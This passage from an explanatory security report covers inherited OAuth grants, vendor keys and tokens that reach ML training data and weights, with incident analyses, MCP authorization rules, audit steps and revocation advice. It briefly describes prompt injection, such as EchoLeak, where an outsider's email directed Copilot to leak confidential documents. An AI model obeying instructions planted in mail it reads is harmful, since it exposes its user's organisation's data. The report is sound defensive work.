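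Microsoft's automation tool, Power Automate, was one of the nine. An attacker could have used the flaw to read the victim's email or the secrets in their Azure Key Vault, where a machine-learning team might keep the keys to its training storage. The victim only had to be logged in to a Microsoft account, even if they didn't use Power Automate.

To repair the flaw, the platform gives each app a unique identifier and puts it in both the label and the web address the code returns to. It refuses to continue if the two identifiers differ. In the attack above, the label would name the attacker's app and the return address would name Dropbox. The two platforms that passed the test, Zapier and IFTTT, already had a similar check. By November 2024, nine of the 16 vulnerable platforms had patched the flaw, six with this repair and three with an extra consent screen.

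The researchers then found related problems in newer systems for AI agents. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 vendors were open to an attack in which the attacker starts connecting a service to their own profile, then sends a victim the link to finish the connection. When the victim follows the link, the platform connects the victim's account to the attacker's profile.

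Eight of the vendors ran token vaults, which store tokens for other companies' agents. A further flaw in these vaults let an attacker who signed up as one customer obtain access meant for another. A company could therefore be exposed even if it allowed no outside apps of its own. Amazon has fixed both problems in its service, Bedrock AgentCore.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. For example, a company can put an MCP server in front of its file store, and any assistant that supports the protocol can request files through it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. One developer can account for many downloads, but the protocol is clearly in wide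 use.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 threats to such systems. It scores each out of 50 by adding five ratings: the damage, the number of users affected, and how easily an attacker could discover, carry out and repeat the attack.

| Threat | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50 |
| Theft of client credentials or tokens during login | 38.5 |
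| A trusted server that turns malicious after a change | 34.5 |
| Theft of tokens from the authorization server's database | 29 |
| Keys and tokens exposed in configuration files | 10 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements, and some look too low for stored credentials. The token database gets 9 out of 10 for damage and 10 for affected users, but 0 for discovery because outsiders would have trouble finding the weakness. Yet the Klue intruder needed only one old credential to reach a similar collection. Configuration files get 0 for both damage and affected users, which is hard to reconcile with the working Hugging Face tokens that Lasso found in public code.

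Inherited access carries the risk that a trusted server will turn malicious, because a new owner could change what the server does while users' approvals remain in place.

The protocol's rules on access changed in July 2026, after Huang and colleagues built their model. The main ones come from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

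| Rule | Status | Effect on a stolen or misdirected credential |
|---|---|---|
| Each token request names the server it is for, and servers reject tokens meant for others | Required | A token for one server does not open another |
| A server never forwards a user's token to another service | Required | Fewer systems handle each token |
| The assistant checks which authorization server sent a login reply, if the reply includes that information | Required | A hostile server has more trouble collecting another server's codes |
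| Access tokens expire quickly | Recommended | A stolen one soon stops working |
| Refresh tokens change when used | Required for applications that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop programs | An old copy stops working |

The rules apply only where a developer uses MCP's authorisation system, which is optional. They also exclude servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the assistant. Those servers should take their credentials from the environment, often from environment variables. The altered Claude Code extension collected the names of environment variables from users' machines.

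Permissions can also build up over time. An assistant should begin with only the access it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a request. Each new request should include the permissions it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. But the procedure has no step for dropping permissions the assistant no longer needs. An assistant that once needed to change a file could still have write access a year later.

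### Are the permissions to blame?

Microsoft answers concerns about Copilot by saying that it shows people only what they already have permission to view. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that the company's guidance of 18 August 2026 keeps this rule. A good argument for this rule is that if all 3,000 employees can open a folder, hiding it from the assistant still leaves it open to a curious colleague or a thief with a stolen password. Correcting the folder's permissions protects it from all of them. An assistant with its own, stricter rules would also miss documents that its users legitimately need.

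This argument works well for the shared folder. The company had been relying on nobody finding it, and the assistant exposed an existing mistake. But the company chose when to turn the assistant on, and doing so before checking old folders made the mistake more dangerous.

Accurate permissions would have limited what Copilot could leak in EchoLeak, but they would not have stopped an outsider's email from directing it. The employee was entitled to read the confidential documents, and the attacker had no permission to read anything. Users also could not have prevented the confusion between apps by correcting their permissions, because the error was in the platform. Luo and colleagues note that the individual apps could not protect themselves either.

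A permission can also be right for a person but too broad for an AI assistant acting for them. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, notes that OAuth records consent once, while an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. A valid grant does not show that the user wanted a particular action. A researcher may need to open every training set in the company, but an assistant summarising the researcher's mail does not. If the assistant inherits all the researcher's access, an attacker could send an email instructing it to open any of those files.

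## How can an organisation find the access it has inherited?

OAuth does not record why a grant exists, so an audit has to combine platform records, such as which software has access and when it last used that access, with what employees know about the purpose of each grant. The audit also has to cover several platforms, since each one lists only the access it issued.

### The audit in six steps

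1. List the access. Export the OAuth grants, API keys, service accounts and signed storage links from every platform the company uses. Then check contracts and invoices for vendors that the exports missed.
2. Find an owner and a purpose for each entry. The owner should be a current employee who can say what would stop working without it.
3. Compare what each credential allows with what the software has used.
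4. Trace each credential's reach to machine-learning assets, including through keys in tickets, documents and code.
5. Rank the entries. Put access that leads to weights or training data first, and within that group start with access that can write or has no owner.
6. Keep, narrow or revoke each one, and set a date for the next check.

Age and idleness are poor guides to the damage a thief could do, though it is tempting to rank the list by them because the platforms supply them. A key to the training bucket is urgent even if a vendor uses it every day.

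An entry that nobody claims is probably inherited. It may still support work that someone depends on, so the auditor should check its recent activity before cancelling it.

### What the platforms report

Google and Microsoft supply much of the information for steps 1 and 3. Google lists the outside applications that have accessed a company's data, and Google's *OAuth log events* describes a separate record of what they did. Microsoft's *View your app details with app governance* describes a tool that tracks applications connected to Entra.

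| Report | What it supplies | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's list of accessed apps | Each application's scopes and number of users | The purpose of the access, and the scopes of Google's own applications |
| Google's OAuth log | The user, the type of request, the network address and the size of the response | Individual requests, in some editions of Workspace |
| Entra's permissions page | Whether an administrator or a user approved each permission | A button to revoke users' own approvals, which takes a script |
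| Microsoft's app governance | When the application last ran, Graph permissions unused for 90 days, and data moved in 30 days | Microsoft's own applications, and accounts that Azure manages for software |
| Entra's unused-application report | Applications that have received no token for 90 days | Office add-ins and several other types |

Microsoft explains that "Over 30 days ago" in the last-used column means it has no exact date, so the application could have last been used five weeks or three years ago. The columns for unused and expiring credentials require an extra licence. Microsoft says Entra separately flags any application credential unused for more than 30 days.

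The permission-usage field covers only Microsoft Graph, so it excludes applications that use a different interface to read files in Azure storage, where a team may keep its model weights. Microsoft's *Secure apps accessing non-Graph APIs using app governance* describes a filter that finds such applications, and an auditor looking for machine-learning assets should probably start with it.

A company that audited its Microsoft applications before the summer of 2026 may need to audit them again. itelio's *Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, says that app governance previously covered only applications with API permissions. In late June, app governance began to include nearly all the others, along with any administrative roles they hold. Microsoft told customers to expect a significant increase in the number of applications they see.

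Google's report on token activity goes back at most 180 days, so an application approved in 2022 can still appear in the list of accessed apps after the record of who approved it has gone. The auditor then has to ask the application's users. Google also manages ordinary application access on a different page from domain-wide delegation, which lets an application act as any user in the organisation.

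Salesforce, GitHub and Amazon's cloud service each list connected applications or keys, but none of these lists can show every company that holds a copy of a key. Cursor could have seen in its own account that a storage key existed, but not where Fireworks had saved it. The auditor has to ask each vendor which credentials it holds and where it keeps them, and compare the answers with the company's own list. Signed Azure links may not appear on any list, so finding them means searching code, documents and chat messages.

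### A sample register

The results belong in a register that someone keeps up to date. These three entries are invented.

| | Evaluation tool | Labelling company | Nightly transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | API key for one model | Storage key held by the vendor | Service account |
| Owner | Head of testing | Data manager | None; the engineer left in 2024 |
| Purpose | Tests each new version | Collects images and returns labels | Copied support tickets for a cancelled project |
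| Allowed | Run the model | Read and write the whole training bucket | Read all tickets, write to a data warehouse |
| Used in the past 90 days | Daily | Two folders | Every night |
| Reach | The model's endpoint | Training images, and weights in the same bucket | Tickets, one of which contains another storage key |
| Decision | Keep | Narrow to the two folders | Revoke |
| Next step | Check again in six months | Issue a new key, then cancel the old one | Replace the key in the ticket and delete the copied data |

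A search for unused applications would have missed the nightly transfer, which ran last night, and a list of OAuth grants would have missed the labelling company, which has a key instead. The owner's answers distinguish the two cases, because the data manager still needs the labels but nobody needs the tickets.

Revoking the transfer does not disable the key in the ticket or delete the warehouse's copy of every ticket, which other software may be able to read.

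Usage figures also need interpretation. A tool that exports data once a year will appear unused in most 90-day reports, so the auditor could remove a permission that the company needs for the next export. A tool can also use a permission it doesn't need, for example by downloading a whole folder to read one file.

### Signs that someone is misusing a token

To catch the theft, Klue's active customers needed to notice a change in how the integration behaved. Kudelski Security's *Klue Supply Chain Compromise and CRM Data Exfiltration Incident Advisory* (2026) recommends regular audits of inactive integrations, but such audits would not have protected those customers.

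The logs that Datadog and Huntress examined contained four kinds of evidence.

| Sign | What the Klue logs contained | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar addresses | Four addresses, at internet providers in the Netherlands, France and Ukraine | Vendors sometimes change servers |
| Scripted clients | Requests labelled "5238", "Python-urllib" or nothing at all | Whoever sends a request chooses its label |
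| Bulk queries across many tables | Reads of sales opportunities, support cases, contacts, contracts and more | A backup or migration can look the same |
| Bursts of failed requests | Errors from tables that were too large or closed to the integration | A faulty software update also causes errors |

Only one of the four addresses had any record of abuse, for spam in March 2026. A company that checked addresses against a list of known attackers would have missed the other three. Comparing them with the addresses Klue normally used would have worked better. That method would still fail if a thief sent requests from the vendor's own servers.

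The client labels helped in investigating the theft but would be unreliable for permanent monitoring. Python-urllib is an ordinary programming tool, and a thief can change one line to replace its name with the genuine integration's. Almost all the malicious requests to Huntress's Salesforce account had the label "5238" or a blank label, while 869 were labelled with a version of Python-urllib. Datadog treats these labels as weaker evidence than the addresses.

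Failed requests are harder for a thief to avoid. A working integration requests the tables it needs, whereas someone exploring a stolen token does not know which tables the token can open or how large they are. In one example from Datadog, the thief requested all the standard fields in the calendar events table and exceeded a limit of 100,000 people and related records.

The logs a company keeps determine what it can search for. Salesforce's ApiTotalUsage log records the network address of each request but not the client label. Its RestApi log records both, and also shows when a client requests further batches of a long result. The thief's use of refresh tokens appeared in only some victims' logs, so a search for that alone would have missed part of the theft.

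### Why a valid token looks normal

Using a stolen token does not cause a failed login. Salesforce recorded the thief's requests under the genuine application's name, "Klue Battlecards", and the token permitted the queries that succeeded. For a similar reason, no alerts went off at Uber when the Fireworks intruder read its drivers' records.

An integration's activity is best compared with its own past activity. An alert could go off when the integration reads tables it has never read before, or ten times its usual number of records. The company has to start collecting that history before a theft happens. It also has to accept some false alarms, particularly from machine-learning teams, whose automated jobs can suddenly copy very large datasets for good reasons.

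*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model of normal behaviour on Amazon's cloud service had a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Automated build and deployment jobs caused 31% of the false positives, because they made requests much faster than people do, which the model could not easily distinguish from data theft. Scoring these jobs by separate rules, together with two other changes, reduced the rate to 4.1%.

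### Why a review can come too late

The Klue thieves copied data on only two days, and Klue's general warning came the day after. A customer that reviewed its integrations quarterly would have had roughly a one in 45 chance of doing so on either day of the theft, and a weekly review would probably have missed the theft too.

A later review can still establish what the thieves took if the logs exist. Huntress obtained query logs from Salesforce and Gong, and advises other victims to ask vendors for any missing logs, though getting them may take hours. It also suggests checking spam folders for extortion emails. Searches of Google's log cover only the past seven days by default, so an administrator who hears of a theft two weeks afterwards could miss it unless they change the dates.

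### Can software pick out the dangerous applications?

A large company may have hundreds of applications to review, and several researchers have tried to automate the first pass. Mahara's thesis of December 2025 scores each Entra application by its permissions. The scores build on ratings from 1 to 5 that language models gave to Graph permissions. Fixed rules set a minimum rating for some permissions, such as 4 for most of those that allow reading across the whole organisation.

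The program then combines the permission scores for each application by taking the largest of four numbers: the median, the highest score, an average weighted towards high scores, and the highest minimum. None of the other three can exceed the highest score, so the result is always the score of the application's riskiest permission. An application with one permission rated 4 therefore starts with the same score as an application with twenty such permissions.

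Next, the program raises the rating by one level if the application can obtain refresh tokens and has any permission rated 3 or more. A backup tool that reads all the company's files overnight would therefore reach the top level, "critical", as would a thief's application with the same permissions. Mahara acknowledges that legitimate administrative tools may cause false alarms.

The thesis reports no error rates, because Mahara had no collection of confirmed malicious applications to test the program on. The ratings also depend on how the question is worded. When Mahara gave one model longer, more cautious instructions, its ratings rose for 394 permissions and fell for 47. With those instructions, nearly nine in ten of the 505 organisation-wide permissions scored 4 or 5. The scores can separate these from minor permissions, but they do little to help an administrator decide which organisation-wide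 ones to investigate first. The program's alerts for newly added permissions may be more useful, since they point to a change.

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) took the application's purpose into account. They found 8,232 Microsoft 365 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace. Across all their sources, however, they could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 applications. They sorted these into 24 groups by description, then used three statistical methods to find applications whose permissions were unusual for their group.

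They also lacked confirmed examples of applications with excessive permissions, so they made some by altering a fifth of the applications, adding rare permissions and removing common ones. The three methods caught between 61% and 91% of the altered applications, and flagged between 31% and 39% of the unaltered ones. Suppose a company has 100 applications, five of which have excessive permissions, and uses the method that caught 91%. That method also flagged 32% of unaltered applications, so the company would get about 35 warnings, of which four or five would be correct. The true share of correct warnings may be somewhat higher, because some of the unaltered applications probably did have excessive permissions.

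Requiring all three methods to agree reduced the list to 139 applications, or 13%. Longo and colleagues do not give an error rate for this stricter rule, but they examined eight of the flagged applications by hand. They write that six had permissions that were hard to justify, but their descriptions of the cases support only four. One of the four was monday.com, a project-management tool that asked for access to every employee's login methods. A fifth application had too few permissions for its job, and the researchers found the permissions of the other three reasonable.

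Two of those three stood out because they limited their access to a single team's data, which is good practice but rare. The opposite mistake occurred with two notification tools, HubSpot and Applauz. They could read Teams conversations, but the methods rated them normal because many similar tools could too.

Both projects examine an application's permissions, so neither would have detected the Klue theft, in which the permissions stayed the same. They also cannot determine whether anyone still needs the application.

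*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared several techniques for detecting suspicious behaviour on ten simulated 36-hour periods, each with about 620,000 events and 52 cases to find. Matching events against fixed patterns found 73% of the cases but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, fixed patterns found nothing, and the best technique, which combines several signals and gives rare ones more weight, found 49%. Without that limit, the best result for accounts and credentials that software uses was 58%. Because these tests were simulated, a real company's results could be quite different.

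A longer history of account permissions may help. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) tried to predict which software accounts would keep gaining permissions. With 15 snapshots of one set of accounts, its method made six false predictions, all about a group of accounts with identical permissions. With 18 or 21 snapshots, it made none about that group. The numbers are small, but an odd pattern may sometimes reflect how a company sets up its accounts and disappear with longer observation.

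### What a vendor's SOC 2 report covers

A customer cannot audit Klue's GitHub tokens, so it usually relies on documents from the vendor. The most common is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months.

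The security criteria for a SOC 2 report include how the vendor grants and removes access, so the report is relevant to leftover credentials. But the vendor describes the system that the report covers, and that description may leave out an abandoned prototype. The accountant also tests samples, and a sample drawn from the vendor's own list of credentials cannot include one the vendor forgot to list. The report may also exclude the vendor's suppliers, such as the cloud company through which the intruder reached Fireworks' development machines.

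A vendor questionnaire is weaker evidence, because the vendor is reporting on itself. An employee at a company like Klue could truthfully write that the company's policy is to remove unused credentials without knowing that one remained. The customer can get more useful answers by asking for a list of every credential the vendor holds for it, the date each was last changed, and the time the vendor would need to cancel them all.

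### Do AI safety laws require any of this?

New laws on advanced AI address security mainly for the companies that develop the largest models. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer or modification. It does not specifically require them to list or review third-party access grants. A developer that took the duty seriously would have to consider any grant that leads to those weights, but the duty does not cover a sales database or, in general, training data.

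SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents. The part of the definition that covers unauthorised access to weights, including theft, applies only if the access results in death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An outside auditor might find a forgotten access grant, but would presumably look for one only if the developer's own commitments covered that kind of access.

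The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the audit described here. It is voluntary, and its security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to authorise access to unreleased weights only for the software and people that need it, and to audit that access at least every six months. The audit should find an old integration with direct access to the weights. It might miss a support tool that can read a ticket containing a storage key, because nobody would have authorised that tool to access the weights.

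Integration vendors such as Klue and Salesloft do not develop frontier models, so these rules do not apply to them. A customer that wants a vendor to promise to remove old credentials has to get that promise in a contract.

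## Which restrictions would have stopped the known attacks?

After an audit, a company can remove access that nobody needs, but Klue's active customers needed their integration, and Cursor needed Fireworks to train its models. Such companies have to keep the access and restrict it. Most restrictions have a gap that at least one of the intruders in 2025 and 2026 could have used.

### Who may connect, and to what

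If a company requires administrator approval, its employees can't connect outside applications on their own. The rule works best against a product that one employee tries out, which is probably how Context.ai's application got into Vercel. It does little about vendors that a company chooses deliberately. An administrator who checked Klue before approving it could hardly have discovered that Klue had an old GitHub token. Older grants may stay in place when the rule takes effect, and storage keys never pass through a consent screen.

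Narrow scopes reduce what a thief can take. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, advises providers to limit each access token to the minimum an application needs, and to particular servers, data and actions. However, a refresh token can obtain access to everything in the grant, so the grant has to be narrow too. Even then, the permitted data may contain passwords. Cursor's key could read only one bucket, but passwords in that bucket opened other systems.

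A key can also gain access to more services without anyone editing it. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, describes a project that had handled only user logins for over a year before the developer turned on a Google AI service. The key in the website's code had no limit on which Google services it could call, and automated requests to Gemini, Google's model, soon ran up more than €54,000 in charges. Limiting the key to the login service would have blocked those requests.

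### Expiry and refresh-token rotation

The GitHub token used to enter Klue probably dated from 2022. If it had been set to expire after 90 days, it would have stopped working years before the theft. Shorter lifetimes for the customers' tokens would have helped much less, because the thieves needed only about a day.

Rotation is a way to detect a stolen refresh token. The provider replaces the token each time an application uses it, and remembers the old one. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain how this exposes a theft:

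1. A thief copies refresh token A from a vendor.
2. The thief uses A. The provider cancels it and issues token B to the thief.
3. The vendor's software, which still has A, tries to use it.
4. The provider receives a cancelled token, which means that two parties have had copies. It cannot tell which is the thief, so it cancels B too.

The result is the same if the vendor uses A first. Neither the thief nor the vendor can obtain more access tokens, and the customer has to approve the application again.

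Rotation works poorly for abandoned integrations. If the vendor has closed, its software never reaches step 3, so the thief can keep exchanging tokens without a conflict. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that unused refresh tokens expire after a period the provider chooses, but this helps only if the period ends before the thief uses the token.

The standard also requires this protection only for applications that cannot keep a secret, such as programs on a user's computer. For software on a vendor's server, it relies on the application's secret, which an intruder on that server may be able to read.

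### Tokens tied to a key

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449, set out a way to make a stolen token useless on its own:

1. The application creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key and gives the provider the public one.
2. The provider ties the access token to the public key.
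3. For every request, the application uses its private key to sign a short proof. The proof covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The server that holds the data checks the proof against the public key, and refuses the request if they don't match.

A thief who finds a token in a log file can't use it if each request also needs a proof signed with the application's private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes another method, which ties the token to a certificate that the application presents when it opens an encrypted connection. Either method works only if both the provider and the vendor support it, so a customer cannot turn it on alone.

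#### If the attacker controls the vendor's server

The intruder at Klue added code to the service that held the customers' tokens. If each token had been tied to a key belonging to Klue, the service would have needed that key for every request, so the intruder's code running inside the service could have used it too.

- If the key was in an ordinary file, the intruder could have copied it along with the tokens and signed requests from any computer.
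- If the key was in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, the intruder could have had the device sign the thieves' requests. Salesforce would have received valid proofs.
- The intruder could also have signed proofs dated in the future and taken them away. Salesforce could have prevented this by requiring each proof to include a random value that it had just issued.

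Fett and colleagues describe how the last two problems arise when hostile code runs inside a browser application. If that code uses the application's key to sign requests on the spot, they write, keeping the code out is probably the only feasible defence at this level. Lodderstedt and colleagues say more generally that the protection fails when an attacker has access to both the token and the key.

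A hardware module would still have helped, because the thieves would have depended on Klue's service and the copying would have stopped when Klue shut it down on 12 June. Ordinary tokens could keep working from the thieves' own servers until someone revoked them.

The advice on OAuth is still changing. The draft *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) extends it to cover threats that researchers have found since RFC 9700.

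### Allowed addresses and short-lived credentials

A service can accept a credential only from network addresses on an approved list. The Klue thieves sent their requests from their own servers, so a list of only Klue's addresses would have blocked them. They might then have sent their requests through Klue's servers, but that route would also have closed on 12 June.

David recommends network limits for every key that a company gives a vendor. Cursor expanded its own limits after the theft, though only "where possible". Some vendors run on cloud services where their addresses change or are shared with other companies. An outdated list of allowed addresses stops the integration from working, and a list that covers a whole cloud provider lets in anyone who rents a server there.

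Short-lived credentials remove the need for a stored key. The platform that runs a job signs a statement identifying the job. The storage service checks the signed statement against a rule the customer has set, then issues a credential that might last an hour, so a copy found four years later is useless.

An intruder who controls the machine running the job can still request new credentials. If the customer's rule allows a labelling company's account to obtain credentials, that company can also keep obtaining them after the contract ends, until someone deletes the rule.

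### Secrets that nobody can read back

Some platforms let customers save a secret that the platform will never display again. Vercel's "sensitive" setting worked this way, and the intruder at Vercel read only variables that were not marked sensitive.

The program that uses the secret still has to receive it in readable form, so this setting protects against someone who gets into the account's settings, but much less against someone who can change the program. Klue could not have protected its customers' tokens this way, because the intruder's code ran inside the service that used them.

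### Giving a thief less to find

A company can remove secrets from agent traces while recording them or by scanning the stored files later. Removing secrets during recording is safer, because otherwise they stay in storage until the scan. Replacing a password with a marker such as "[password]" keeps the rest of the trace useful for training. Error reports and debugging files can contain the same passwords, so the company has to remove them there too. If the agent uses credentials that last an hour, any that the company misses will probably have expired before it shares the trace.

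Sending suppliers less data, and deleting it after use, works even when every other control fails. Cursor's attacker would have obtained fewer traces and passwords. The drawback is that a team may want old data to train a later model or investigate a fault in the current one.

Keeping training data in separate storage limits what one key can open. The labelling company in the sample register could read model weights only because the team kept them in the same bucket as the images. Cursor had already set up a bucket for sharing data with Fireworks, so the key by itself opened nothing else. According to 杨, Fireworks has moved some training jobs since the breach to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

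Limits on outbound transfers, which RAND includes at its fourth security level, work best for large models. If a company allows 10 gigabytes a day to leave its training network, copying a 1-terabyte set of weights would take 100 days. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so a thief could copy it in less than two days. The limit would hardly slow the theft of an evaluation set and would not slow the theft of a storage key.

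### The controls against five incidents

In the table below, "would stop" means the control would have blocked the known route to the loss, and "would limit" means the thieves would probably have got less or had less time. Each judgement assumes the company best placed to apply the control had done so before the attack.

| Control | Drift | Klue | Context.ai and Vercel | Fireworks | Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
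| Administrator approval | No effect: customers chose the product | No effect: customers chose the product | Would stop, if the administrator had refused the app | No effect: customers chose the supplier | No effect: no new app involved |
| Narrow scopes | Would limit: fewer support cases to search | Would limit: fewer kinds of record | Unknown: takeover method unpublished | No effect for Cursor, whose key was already narrow; unknown for Uber | Unknown: the contractor may have needed Mythos |
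| Expiry and rotation | Would limit: thieves used the tokens for at least ten days | Would stop: the old GitHub token would have expired | Unknown: last normal use of the grant unpublished | Would limit: passwords in old traces might have expired | No effect: the contractor's access was current |
| Tokens tied to a key | Unknown: thieves may have had Drift's key too | Would limit, if nobody could copy the key | Unknown: takeover method unpublished | No effect on Cursor's storage key, which was not an OAuth token | Unknown: type of credential unpublished |
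| Allowed addresses | Would limit: thieves would have needed Drift's servers | Would limit: thieves would have needed Klue's servers | Unknown: takeover method unpublished | Would limit: thieves would have needed Fireworks' machines | Would limit: outsiders would have needed the contractor's network |
| Short-lived identity | Would limit: fewer working keys in support cases | Would stop: no old GitHub token to steal | Would limit: fewer lasting keys in variables | Would limit: a copied key would soon have expired | No effect: the access belonged to a person |
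| Secrets that cannot be read back | No effect: Drift's software had to read the tokens | No effect: Klue's software had to read the tokens | Would stop: the intruder got only readable variables | Unknown: how the intruder read the jobs' secrets is unpublished | No effect: the contractor already had the login |
| Secrets removed from traces and tickets | Would limit: fewer keys to find | No effect on the business records | No effect: the applications needed the keys | Would limit: Cursor's attacker would have had only the traces | No effect: no traces involved |
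| Less data, kept for less time | Would limit: fewer old support cases | Would limit: fewer old records | Would limit: fewer old keys | Would limit: fewer old traces | Unknown: leaked Mercor data reportedly helped |
| Separate training storage | No effect: no known theft from training storage | No effect: no known theft from training storage | No effect: no known theft from training storage | No effect for Cursor, which already had it; unknown for others | No effect: nobody reported copied data |
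| Limits on outbound weights | No effect: no known theft of weights | No effect: no known theft of weights | No effect: no known theft of weights | Unknown: size of the weights unpublished | No effect: the group used the model in place |

It isn't clear that any of these controls would have stopped the Drift, Fireworks or Mythos incidents, partly because nobody has published how the intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account or obtained Fireworks' internal credentials. The right control at either point might have prevented everything that followed.

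The Mythos entries are the least certain. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The Next Web describes the group's Discord channel as one for gathering intelligence on unreleased models. If the contractor's employee helped willingly, they could have passed many technical checks and shared the results. Restricting the account to the models the employee was evaluating would have been more useful than those checks, unless Mythos was one of them.

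Short-lived credentials, address limits and smaller data holdings would each have helped in four of the five incidents. But an intruder on the vendor's own server could get past an address list, a key-bound token and a short-lived credential, so a company that adopts all three may gain less protection than it expects. Deleting old data and removing secrets from what remains would still help against that intruder.

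### How quickly did the companies respond?

| Company | When it learned of the problem | What it did | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | By 12 June | Disabled Klue's application for all customers on 17 June | Thieves had copied records on 11 and 12 June |
| Vercel | Not published; first bulletin on 19 April | Told customers to replace readable secrets, and improved its controls | The intruder had read the variables |
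| Cursor | Not published | Withdrew Fireworks' key and its access to shared datasets | The attacker had copied the traces |
| Notion | Evening of 2 November | Disconnected by the next morning and deleted its data on 4 November | Intruders had taken the transcripts |

All four responses came after the first theft. Notion disconnected in less than a day, about as fast as a customer reasonably can, but still lost its customers' transcripts. A quick response mainly protects whatever the thief has not yet used, such as the model key that the thieves in Read and McCarthy's case barely used for four days.

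Salesforce could disconnect every customer from Klue at once, including those that had not read their email, but it did so after Klue had already acted. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* (2026) reports that Klue deactivated the compromised tokens on 12 June and turned off its connections to other services, including HubSpot, Zoom and Google Drive. Salesforce's disconnection guarded against further misuse, but it also cut off customers who had lost nothing.

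Cursor's response shows why withdrawing one key may not be enough. Cursor's timeline puts the withdrawal before 29 October, the day the attacker used a different stolen credential to plant the altered extension. Cursor eventually replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, starting with the riskiest. It also asked the outside services that had issued its customers' exposed keys to revoke them, which could protect customers who had not yet read the warning.

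By 20 April, Vercel had also begun to release product improvements, including stronger defaults for environment variables and a page where a team can review all of them. The stronger defaults should help customers who would never have found the "sensitive" setting. They do not protect a key that an intruder has already read, so customers still had to replace exposed secrets.

### When a clean-up breaks something

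These responses disrupted the companies' services. Cursor temporarily disabled internal and product services "well beyond what the evidence required", which interrupted some of its features. Notion turned off Insights. Fireworks' customers lost the tools they had used to move their own datasets. Companies usually accept such disruption after a theft, but it is harder to justify for routine cleanup when nobody has attacked.

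In August 2026 a routine clean-up at Lucidworks, which sells AI-assisted search software, cancelled credentials that customers were using. According to Lucidworks (2026), a regular job compared each customer's integrations with a list and replaced those that seemed outdated. After a code change, the job received only part of the list, so it treated active integrations as outdated and recreated them with new credentials, which stopped the old ones from working.

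The failures began at about 17:00 UTC on 5 August, but Lucidworks did not declare an incident until 7 August. They came in irregular bursts, so customers' problems seemed unrelated. The job also broke tokens for assistants that customers had embedded in their websites, and for software that collected usage data. Lucidworks turned the job off on 7 August and released a permanent fix on 12 August.

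Lucidworks says the incident affected only a handful of its search customers. Its standard search product could fall back to matching keywords when the AI service was unreachable, which limited the damage. Customers with custom versions did not necessarily have that fallback.

The same mistake could easily happen in an audit of inherited access, because no platform has a complete list of a company's integrations. When an integration is missing from a list, it makes more sense to look for its owner than to cancel it automatically. A check for recent use would probably have saved the Lucidworks customers' credentials.

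Edge Impulse, a platform for building machine-learning models, began a much narrower revocation in January. According to its *API Key revocation January 29, 2026* (2026), an internal review had found a page that might reveal the keys of public projects. The company fixed the page the same day and began replacing only those projects' development keys. It also told users where they would see a notice if their key had changed. The company knew exactly which keys were at risk, which is rarely true of a forgotten integration.

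### Revoking access in stages

A company can reduce the risk of an outage by making each step reversible for as long as possible:

1. Start with the credentials that lead to training data or weights.
2. If someone still needs the integration, install a new credential while the old one still works.
3. Suspend the old credential without deleting it, if the platform allows this.
4. Wait until every scheduled job has had a chance to run. A monthly export needs at least a month.
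5. Delete the old credential, and then any copied data that nobody needs.

A company that delays suspending credentials that seem unused may end up suspending many at once, which makes the resulting failures much harder to trace and repair. Suppose it has 100 such credentials, and five of them are in fact needed. Suspending all 100 together would cause five failures at about the same time, while suspending ten a week would cause about one failure every two weeks.

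But under the weekly plan, the average credential stays active for an extra 4.5 weeks. Across the 100 credentials, that adds 450 weeks, or about 8.7 years, of exposure. With the earlier placeholder of a 1% yearly chance of loss per credential, the chance of losing at least one during that time is about 8%. Suspending the ten most dangerous credentials in the first week means they carry none of this extra risk.

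After a known theft, the company should cancel the exposed credentials at once, accept the interruption, and look for any credentials the intruder created. 杨 reports that Fireworks cancelled its affected credentials and blocked attackers from creating new ones.

### Who should bear the cost?

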